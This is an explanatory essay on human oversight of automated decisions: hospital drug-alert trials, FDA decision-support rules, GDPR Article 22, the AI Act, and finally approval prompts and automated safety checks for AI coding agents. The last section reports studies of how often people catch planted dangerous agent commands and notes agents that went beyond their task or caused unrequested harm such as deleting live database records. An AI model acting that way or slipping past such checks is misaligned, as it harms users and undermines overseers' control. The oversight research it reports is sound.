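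In the alert group, four of the 52 patients involved in alerts had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, was not given it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one and three days for warfarin. The researchers found no infection or clot caused by the delays, but the university's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial after about six months, a few weeks early. The board had initially questioned whether the trial was ethical because it was so sure that the alert would work and that the control group would be worse off without it.

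The trial can't show whether the alert did more good than harm, because it measured orders rather than bleeding. Strom and Schinnar point out that someone would need to review the records of patients who received both drugs to find out how many were injured. The ethics board stopped a visible harm without knowing how much harm the alert prevented. That is defensible in an experiment on patients, but a hospital choosing a permanent policy would need to know both how much harm the alert causes and how much it prevents.

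The design of the exceptions may also have contributed to the delays. The alert included instructions for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, but none for those who urgently needed warfarin, although clinicians could still phone the pharmacy. Two of the four delays involved warfarin. A clearer route for urgent cases might have prevented some of the delays, though every exception also makes the block easier to get around.

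Whether to prescribe these two drugs together depends on the patient. An interlock on a power press is simpler because the safe condition is always the same and a press that stays open hurts nobody. After the trial, the hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists, and Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason. Strom told HCPLive that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. He gave the example of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, being prescribed to a pregnant woman.

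A hospital can follow this advice by sorting alerts into levels. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts intercepted 97 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54 percent and reminders 1 percent. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the differences are not all due to the strength of the alert. The paper recommends keeping the mandatory level for contraindications, cases in which a patient should not have the drug. But the Philadelphia trial showed that intercepting a prescription doesn't always benefit the patient, so a hospital that relies on hard stops also has to check for delayed treatment.

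Companies must show that a new drug is safe and effective. Strom and Schinnar argued that prescribing software also needs formal evaluation, because it too affects patients. In 2009, the federal government appropriated $34 billion to promote health information technology. The Leapfrog Group, an employers' organisation that strongly supported electronic prescribing, wanted the government to require testing and monitoring as part of that programme.

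### Lighter regulation when a clinician can check

Congress instead exempted much of this software from regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 changed the legal definition of a device to exclude clinical decision support (software that helps clinicians decide what to do) if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or published guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

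FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance is not binding, so developers may take another approach as long as it satisfies the statute. The FDA lists drug-interaction and allergy alerts among the functions that can qualify. A company can sell alerts that qualify without even the premarket notification that AECL needed for the Therac-25. The government can still bring a function back under device regulation if it finds, after public notice and comment, that serious harm is reasonably likely.

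There is a sensible case for this exemption. Much of the software does little more than bring a published guideline to a doctor's attention, and a doctor with time and the relevant facts can reject bad advice. But the argument depends on the doctor actually checking, and the FDA has recognised automation bias as a threat to that. Its guidance of September 2022 discussed the problem at length, and the January 2026 revision changed how the agency takes it into account:

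| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Where automation bias counts | Mainly in deciding whether software supports a clinician's judgement or directs it | In deciding whether a clinician can independently review the recommendation |
| A single recommendation | Makes automation bias more likely; software does not qualify | Still does not qualify, but the FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold |
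| Risk scores for a disease | Do not qualify | The FDA will not enforce device rules for some, such as a score for future heart disease based on familiar measurements |
| Urgent decisions | Fail two conditions, on supporting judgement and on independent review | Fail the independent-review condition |
| Explaining the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

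In its revision, FDA (2026) still takes automation bias into account and holds that urgency makes it worse. Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm in a presentation for the agency, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that urgency remains relevant to independent review. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore still a device, as is software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours.

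Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA made substantial changes without first seeking public comment, and they ask whether it put innovation ahead of patient safety. They add that enforcement discretion lets the agency change its position later without reinterpreting the law.

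Covington's reading seems right for urgent software, but the change is larger for software that gives one answer. The 2022 guidance warned that users are more likely to accept a single output as correct without considering other information, and FDA staff had treated a list of options as safer for that reason. The new version replaces this warning with a test of whether only one option is clinically appropriate. That is a poor test for automation bias, which causes harm when the software is wrong. If the software has wrongly ruled out the alternatives, the clinician sees one confident recommendation and has to think of the others unaided.

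The exemption may also favour weaker safeguards. Software does not qualify if it is meant to replace or direct a clinician's judgement, which arguably rules out hard stops but not alerts that clinicians can dismiss. The exemption also requires that clinicians should not rely primarily on the software, a condition easily met by an interaction alert that almost everyone overrides.

The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the independent-review condition by describing the software's inputs, method, data and validation, and by giving relevant facts about the patient. Clinicians can use this information to check a recommendation, but in experiments physicians have followed wrong AI advice even when they could examine the evidence themselves. According to the guidance, developers may sometimes need usability tests to see whether their software meets the condition. In a test as demanding as the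 simulator trials in NUREG-0711, developers would give clinicians some wrong recommendations and count how many they rejected.

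## Laws that require human oversight of automated decisions

American law regulates clinical software more lightly when a clinician can check its advice. Similarly, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further and requires human oversight of AI systems in areas such as hiring and credit. Regulators can fine companies that break either EU law, but neither law sets a minimum for how many mistakes the overseers must catch.

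### What "solely" automated means

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the leading judgment on the article, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union quoted two examples from the regulation's preamble: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

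An organisation may still fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" creates a loophole. If it is read literally, a decision stops being solely automated once an employee clicks to confirm it, so a lender could escape the restrictions by paying someone to approve every computed refusal. Regulators tried to close this loophole with guidance. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that a body of European data protection authorities said oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK regulator said that rubber-stamping a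 decision does not take it outside Article 22. Neither precisely defined meaningful oversight.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. It scores each person based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved, and sends the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said the lenders made the decisions.

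The state data protection authority declined to act, and OQ went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in the law. If the lender's refusal alone counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender would not have the information to explain it. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

*Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on the judgment, notes that a bank employee made the final decision, so a person had formally taken part. The Court still held that SCHUFA's calculation counts as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Michalsons puts it. The most important fact, quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, was that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated)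 decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

After this judgment, a company can't rely on merely having an employee at the end of the process, because the test is how far the machine's output settles the result. But the Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score, and a bank that refuses 80 percent of low scorers has a better argument that the score doesn't settle the result than one that refuses 99 percent. The case also concerned a score that one company sold to another, so a bank that calculates its own scores and has its own staff approve them has some room to argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it. The Court did not ban credit scoring, and it sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised the practice.

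How often people follow the machine is useful evidence of whether their involvement is nominal, but like the override rate for hospital alerts, it can't show whether they are reading the files. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. This gives organisations a reason to produce some disagreement, which can make their decisions worse. Suppose an algorithm answers yes or no and is right in 90 cases out of 100. A reviewer who overrides 10 answers at random will on average correct one mistake and introduce nine, leaving 82 correct decisions. Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are correct.

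### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The AI Act applies its oversight rules to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for uses such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, including credit. Others are parts of products that already have their own safety rules. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, while Article 26 concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

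| Subject | What the provider must build (Article 14) | What the deployer must arrange (Article 26) | What nobody must demonstrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A system whose overseers can understand its relevant abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output | Overseers with the necessary competence and training | That overseers recognise some minimum share of wrong outputs |
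| Automation bias | A system whose overseers can remain aware that they may rely on it too much | Training and support | That awareness makes them rely on it less |
| Intervention | Ways to ignore, override or reverse an output and to stop the system safely | Overseers with the authority to intervene | That their overrides correct more errors than they introduce |
| Working conditions | Nothing specific | The "necessary support" | That overseers have enough time for each case |

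Article 14 names automation bias, so its drafters evidently knew about the research. Their remedy was to keep overseers aware of the tendency, a weak safeguard that belongs with training at the bottom of the order of precedence. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew that the aid could be wrong and still followed most of its incorrect advice.

Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the Act for making nobody responsible for the person and the machine as a combined system. The provider had to design for oversight, but the organisation using the system only had to follow the provider's instructions. It had no duty to train the overseers, give them authority or arrange their shifts to prevent fatigue. The adopted Article 26 partly answers this criticism by requiring competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't limit overseers' hourly caseloads or the length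 of their shifts.

They also doubted that companies could be trusted to assess their own compliance, which the draft allowed for many systems. The adopted Act kept self-assessment for most stand-alone uses. It also has no counterpart to the simulator trials used in nuclear licensing.

The Act's strictest oversight rule concerns systems that identify people at a distance, such as by comparing faces in camera footage with a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. This exception is significant because a false match can be especially harmful when it leads to an arrest or deportation.

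Software could enforce the two-person check by withholding a match until two people had approved it, though they might approve it without checking carefully. Requiring separate checks is sensible, since the pairs in Skitka's experiment shared a display and did no better than individuals. But both reviewers will still compare the same two pictures, which the software selected because the faces look alike, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

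Overseers can also have very different amounts of influence. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the example of a route planner. The software may offer one route that the driver can only accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or ask questions and revise the plan as the driver answers. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues argue that Article 22 and Article 14 do not account for this variety. They think repeated involvement gives a person the best chance to notice problems, but acknowledge that it makes the outcome harder to predict and explain.

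### The postponement and the missing detail

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of these duties were due to start. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS's page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Until December 2027, a person harmed by a credit-scoring system can rely on Article 22 but not on the AI Act's oversight rules.

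What Article 14 requires in practice will depend largely on technical standards. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, including on human oversight. The work fell behind schedule, and the Commission gave this as a reason for postponing the duties. Companies may comply in other ways, but once the EU has officially adopted a standard for the Act, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers.

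A good standard could make Article 14 more specific by describing tests with realistic workloads and deliberate errors, just as NUREG-0711 did for the vague requirement of "state-of-the-art" control rooms. But a standard that required only a stop button and a training certificate would give companies legal protection without evidence that oversight works, much as the FAA's guidance let Boeing assume that pilots would respond immediately.

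### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, studied what governments expected human oversight to do. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, read academic articles and news reports, and looked for documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States. One kind predicts whether defendants will reoffend or miss court. The other, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helps child welfare staff decide which families to investigate. He found 41 documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of guidance, and 10 manuals, policies and court rulings on the risk assessments. He sorted them by the main principle each stressed.

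| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict or regulate "solely" automated decisions | 20, all laws or bills | GDPR Article 22 |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14, including all 10 on the risk assessments | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision on high-impact federal matters |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7, mostly guidance | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

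Green didn't sample the policies at random, and he chose the American risk assessments because they were controversial, so these numbers don't show how common each approach is worldwide. But among the policies he surveyed, legislators used the weakest approach most often. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't affect systems in which a person already makes the final decision, and these include most of the algorithms that cause public controversy.

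Green's first criticism is that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. Besides the experiments on automation bias, he cites evidence from policing and the courts. London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often departed from risk assessments, usually to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Green argues that the features meant to make oversight meaningful don't solve the problem. Judges can already override the algorithm, explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and people give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises.

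His evidence is less uniform than this summary suggests, and he acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors. A system for detecting unemployment fraud in Michigan also shows that poor oversight can be better than none. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check, and if nobody answered, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong when no person was involved, compared with 44 percent when one was. The lower rate is still unacceptable, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole difference.

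The second criticism is that oversight makes bad algorithms look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this contradictory because the score is useless if it can't change a sentence, and if it can, it needs to be good enough to do so. He is a little hard on the court, since a score could make no difference in one case and still influence others, but he is right that a judge's discretion doesn't make an inaccurate score more accurate.

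Oversight also makes it easier to blame the person closest to the mistake. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the software misidentified people 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The investigators may well have been careless, but they did not choose to buy and use the software.

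### Asking for evidence before adoption

Green proposes that government agencies should have to justify an important algorithm in writing before they use it. An agency would first check whether the law should ban the use outright. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If judgement is essential and the algorithm is poor, people should decide without it. If the rules are clear and the algorithm is good, it could decide mostly or entirely alone. In other cases, people should continue to decide by themselves unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

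Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with an algorithm would have to test the combination, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who would use it. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the tests suggested that decisions improved and that the officials could oversee it. It would then have to keep monitoring how officials used the algorithm, for example by recording overrides and checking them for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report and get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

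This would address what the AI Act leaves out. None of the policies Green surveyed required agencies to test how well people worked with an algorithm before adopting it. Such tests can be small, since the heart-sound experiment needed only 48 participants. But officials who know they are in a study will probably check more carefully than they would on an ordinary afternoon with 200 files waiting, so monitoring after adoption is at least as important as the initial test.

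Public approval is a weaker safeguard against technical failure. Council members can decide whether they want facial recognition in their city, but most can't tell whether an experiment on reviewers was well designed. They would need independent experts, as the nuclear regulator does.

### Adding a person without regulating the system

Crootof and colleagues call the usual legislative mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after "men are better at" and "machines are better at", a common nickname for the Fitts list. Lawmakers notice that algorithms are rigid, make strange errors and can reproduce prejudice, while people are flexible and understand context. They add a person and expect to get the strengths of both. But the person may be too slow to use that flexibility, may introduce new prejudice, or may just accept the machine's answer. The combination has weaknesses that neither has alone, and a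 law that only requires a person to be present doesn't address them.

Increasing human control can make a system less safe, as it did on the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain*, where nobody had designed the manual mode, the display and the training to work together. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards against accidentally transferring the steering to another station. In August 2017, the crew made such a transfer by accident. The type showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman noticed the change, and the ship hit another vessel. Ten sailors died.

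Lawmakers also rarely specify what the person is for. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible purposes:

- correcting errors, bias or decisions that don't suit the circumstances
- keeping things going, or stopping them safely, when the system fails
- giving reasons for a decision
- protecting the dignity of the person affected
- providing somebody to hold responsible
- showing that something has been done about automation
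- slowing the process down
- preserving jobs
- helping people use the system

These purposes need different arrangements. A person correcting errors needs time, independent information and practice, none of which is needed just to slow the process down. Someone who is there to take responsibility should have real power over the outcome, or they become the moral crumple zone Elish described. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to choose the purpose first and then regulate the design, training and working conditions it requires. They offer railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models, though regulators find it much easier to count collisions than to measure whether a welfare decision respected someone's dignity.

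Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, had drawn a similar conclusion from five case studies of laws that either added a person or removed one. She argued that in each case, the value policymakers wanted to protect became more vulnerable or their goal became harder to achieve. She took her title from Bainbridge because she thought lawmakers were repeating the engineers' mistake of focusing on what the machine could do and neglecting its relationship with the person.

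### When a human makes the decision worse

If people often override good advice, one answer is to stop them from doing so. In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that the law should sometimes require this. She observes that legislators tend to demand a human decision-maker most strongly where the stakes are highest. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than people, human involvement does the most harm in those decisions. She proposes a right to demand automation, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people.

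Lobel's main complaint is that critics list an algorithm's failures without asking how often people fail at the same task. She wants lawmakers to compare people and algorithms on accuracy, speed, consistency, availability, how well each can explain its decisions, how easily others can detect its failures, and how fast it improves. One of her better examples is clearing old criminal records. Many people legally entitled to this never get it because they have to apply, and automation could move that burden to the state. The software would apply a fairly clear rule in a person's favour, and requiring an official to review each file could leave people waiting for years.

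Some of her other evidence is weaker. She cites a US government figure that human error is behind 94 percent of serious road crashes, but a machine might not have avoided those crashes and might cause others. She also points out that airliners must be on autopilot to fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation. That safety rule does require automation, but trained pilots remain in the cockpit to deal with its failures. A system that does better on average can still fail badly in unusual conditions, as happened with faulty sensors on the 737 MAX.

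Lobel and Green both believe that people often make decisions worse when they override algorithms, and Green also accepts that a trustworthy algorithm can make rule-based decisions with little or no human involvement. They differ mainly about what should happen before there is good evidence. Green would keep people in charge until an agency shows that an algorithm helps, whereas Lobel would count the harm done by human decisions in the meantime. Green's default is safer for new and poorly tested systems, especially those that affect people's liberty. But agencies should also have to measure the quality of their existing human decisions, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the algorithm is an improvement.

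### Dignity and the chance to object

Some European lawyers regard having a human decision-maker as a fundamental right, not only as a way to make decisions more accurate. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, worried that a person's "data shadow", the image that records give of them, would come to matter more than the person. On this view, an automated loan refusal may wrong the applicant even if it is correct, because nobody considered them as an individual.

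Tal Zarsky, another legal scholar, has called this view "neo-Luddite". Rubber-stamping is also a problem for it. If people deserve a human decision because they deserve somebody's attention, an official who signs an automated refusal without reading it doesn't give them that attention. The dignity argument therefore requires the reviewer to consider the case, though not to be more accurate than the machine.

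A more practical version of the argument concerns contestability. People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision and give their side to someone who can change it. Reviewing a challenged decision also suits human abilities much better than monitoring does, because the reviewer looks at one case, knows what the complaint is, and may receive evidence that the machine never had. OQ, for example, said that some of SCHUFA's data about her was wrong. A reviewer could investigate that claim without being any better than SCHUFA at predicting who repays loans. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers under conditions close to these.

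Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden of challenging a decision on the people it has already harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. Secrecy makes this worse, since OQ could hardly challenge the weights in her score without seeing them. The right is much more useful if the organisation has to explain its decision and makes it easy to object.

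Requiring a human decision for everyone can also harm the people it is supposed to respect. Suppose software wrongly refuses a benefit to 20 of every 1,000 eligible applicants, and officials would wrongly refuse 50. Using officials for the sake of dignity would deprive another 30 people of money they were entitled to. Lobel cites experiments in which patients were willing to accept worse health care to have a human decision-maker, and treats this as irrational. A patient might reasonably make that choice about their own care, but that doesn't justify imposing it on others.

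Much of this conflict goes away when software makes the first decision and a person reviews any objection. Article 22 allows roughly this arrangement when a contract requires automation or the person affected consents to it. But it works only if the review can undo the harm. A lender can reconsider a refused loan within days. In Michigan, the state was taking money from people's wages before some of them knew they had been accused, so a person needed to review those cases before the state acted.

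## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

AI coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, are programs that use a large language model to carry out programming tasks. Unlike Michigan's fraud system, they originally had to wait for a person's approval before most consequential actions. The developer who gives the agent a task is usually also its operator, and may have to answer dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day.

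### From a task to a permission prompt

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The language model can only produce text, so the program around it provides tools for actions such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command. The model proposes a tool call, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next step. The agent might search the code, edit two files, install a package, run the tests and delete some temporary files.

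The permission prompt shows the developer the agent's proposed command, and the program does nothing until the developer approves or refuses it. The prompt is an interlock, though it can detect only a key press. Reviewing the finished code later is no substitute. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

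Developers can turn off some or all approval prompts. An allow-rule lets the agent run certain commands without approval, such as the one that starts the project's tests. Many prompts also have a "don't ask again" option, and a bypass mode removes the prompts altogether. A narrow allow-rule does little harm, but a rule for a programming language such as Python is very broad, because a Python program can do almost anything the developer's own account can do.

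Broad allow-rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent had rules allowing Python or similar languages, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing everything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all users or of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, which means the developer had approved every action in advance.

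### "SHOULD" in a technical standard

Many agents connect to databases, calendars and other outside systems through the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). Under the version dated 28 July 2026, there "SHOULD" always be a human who can refuse a tool call (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The previous version had the same wording (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

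The capitalized words have conventional meanings in technical standards. "MUST" marks a requirement, so software that ignores it does not conform. "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, after considering the consequences. "MAY" marks something optional. An application that never asks its user anything can therefore still conform to the protocol.

The same document has stricter rules on other matters. A server, the program that offers the tools, MUST check its inputs and control who has access. An application that connects to a server over the web MUST reject any tool whose definition contains a badly formed header name. But applications SHOULD ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and SHOULD show the user what they are about to send, so one that deletes files without asking may still comply with the standard.

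There are practical reasons to recommend human approval rather than require it. Engineers can test a header name by inspecting the messages that two programs exchange, but those messages don't show whether a person saw a prompt. Some agents also work overnight with nobody at the screen, and the protocol deliberately leaves user interface design to each application. Even a "MUST" would apply only to software that claims to conform. Because the protocol is a voluntary standard, its rule on human approval is legally advisory.

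### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93 percent. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex.

Users may be approving commands without reading them, but the approval rate alone doesn't show this, just as override rates don't show whether doctors read hospital alerts. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer concerned only with safety would approve 99.9 percent. On that assumption, Claude Code's users refuse far more commands than they need to for safety, presumably for other reasons. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65 percent said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34 percent said they did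 so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

That also helps explain why users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the whole job in terms the developer cares about, so the developer can easily see when it leaves something out, and rejecting it before the work begins saves effort later. Users reject 3 percent of permission prompts. The difference is good evidence that developers don't approve everything they are shown, but weaker evidence that they read commands carelessly, because a plan is much more likely than a single command to need changing.

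### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic had to plant dangerous commands to find out whether people catch them. It was considering auto mode, in which an automated check examines each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because the study changed only the text on the screen. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while the automated check blocked 937 (89 percent).

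Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the check allowed. The other numbers follow:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The person alone stops 143 commands, the check alone stops 937 (89.0 percent), and the two together stop 943 (89.6 percent). Adding the person to the check therefore stops only six more commands.

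Human review is most useful for commands that the check allows, but the testers did especially badly on those 116 commands. If people and the check made their mistakes independently, the testers should have stopped about 16 of them (13.6 percent), but they stopped only six (5 percent). Perhaps whatever led the check to allow these commands also made them look harmless to people. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted, so the pattern might come from one or two that were hard for both to catch.

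Whether stopping six more dangerous commands is worthwhile depends on how much time it takes. Suppose again that one command in a thousand is dangerous. People would then have to answer about 1.05 million prompts to see all 1,053 dangerous commands. At five seconds a prompt, that is nearly 1,500 hours of work, or about 240 hours for each extra command stopped. A company protecting a payment system might accept that, but it could surely use the time better.

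The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This resembles the vigilance decrement, although Anthropic relates the decline to the number of prompts and not to time. Some of the drop may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who approved things quickly from the start. The position of the planted command may also have contributed, since Anthropic doesn't say whether it was chosen at random.

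The study has some larger weaknesses. The testers were working on a project that meant nothing to them, so a wrong approval could not harm them. Developers might read more carefully when the files are their own. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated and met a dangerous command within a single session, whereas a real developer might go months without seeing one. The experiments on rare targets suggest that this would make real developers less likely to notice it. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but the testers caught so few dangerous commands that developers could catch several times as many and still miss half.

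Anthropic designed the study around its own product and has a commercial interest in the answer. Fewer interruptions let an agent work for longer, and in the same article Anthropic advertises that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. The article also doesn't report how often the check blocks harmless commands, which readers need to know to judge it, because a check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053. Anthropic says that about 10 percent of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a blocked action, but not how many of those actions were dangerous.

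It also offers some evidence from real use. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower for that reason alone.

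Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The agent sometimes went beyond what it was supposed to do, and in most of those cases the participant had explicitly approved the action. Letting participants write general rules in advance worked worse than asking them about each action or having a model decide. They set most of their rules to "ask", so they were still prompted for those decisions.

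### What developers say about their own checking

Developers' accounts suggest that many approve actions without much scrutiny, although most think they are careful about the dangerous ones. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought that prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

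In the same survey, 77 percent of developers said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. This is hard to reconcile with the tester study, in which people approved 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands. The developers may be better than the testers at spotting danger. Or they may sincerely believe they check risky requests but fail to notice when one is risky, because they have to read a request to know that it needs a closer look.

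About half of the respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Of these, 61 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other respondents, a difference that could easily be chance. An employer therefore can't assume that a developer who reviews code thoroughly also reads commands before approving them.

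Developers who knew about the risks were no more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems where failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did. Some unmeasured difference in how these developers work probably explains the pattern, since awareness is unlikely to make people careless. Still, these findings give little reason to expect much from warning campaigns.

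These are self-reports from people who volunteered through LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey site. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, very fast responses, apparent bots and other unusable submissions. Comparisons within the group are more informative than the percentages, which probably don't hold for all developers.

Studies of supervision as a whole give a more favourable picture. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combines 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers. It concludes that professional developers control the agent rather than "vibe coding", which means accepting what it produces without examining the code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers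 also worked. These developers set limits before starting, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

So a developer who clicks through prompts may still be paying attention in other ways. Watching the agent and stopping it when it goes wrong may be more useful than answering every prompt. But the developer has to interrupt in time, and interrupting can't undo a deletion that took a fraction of a second.

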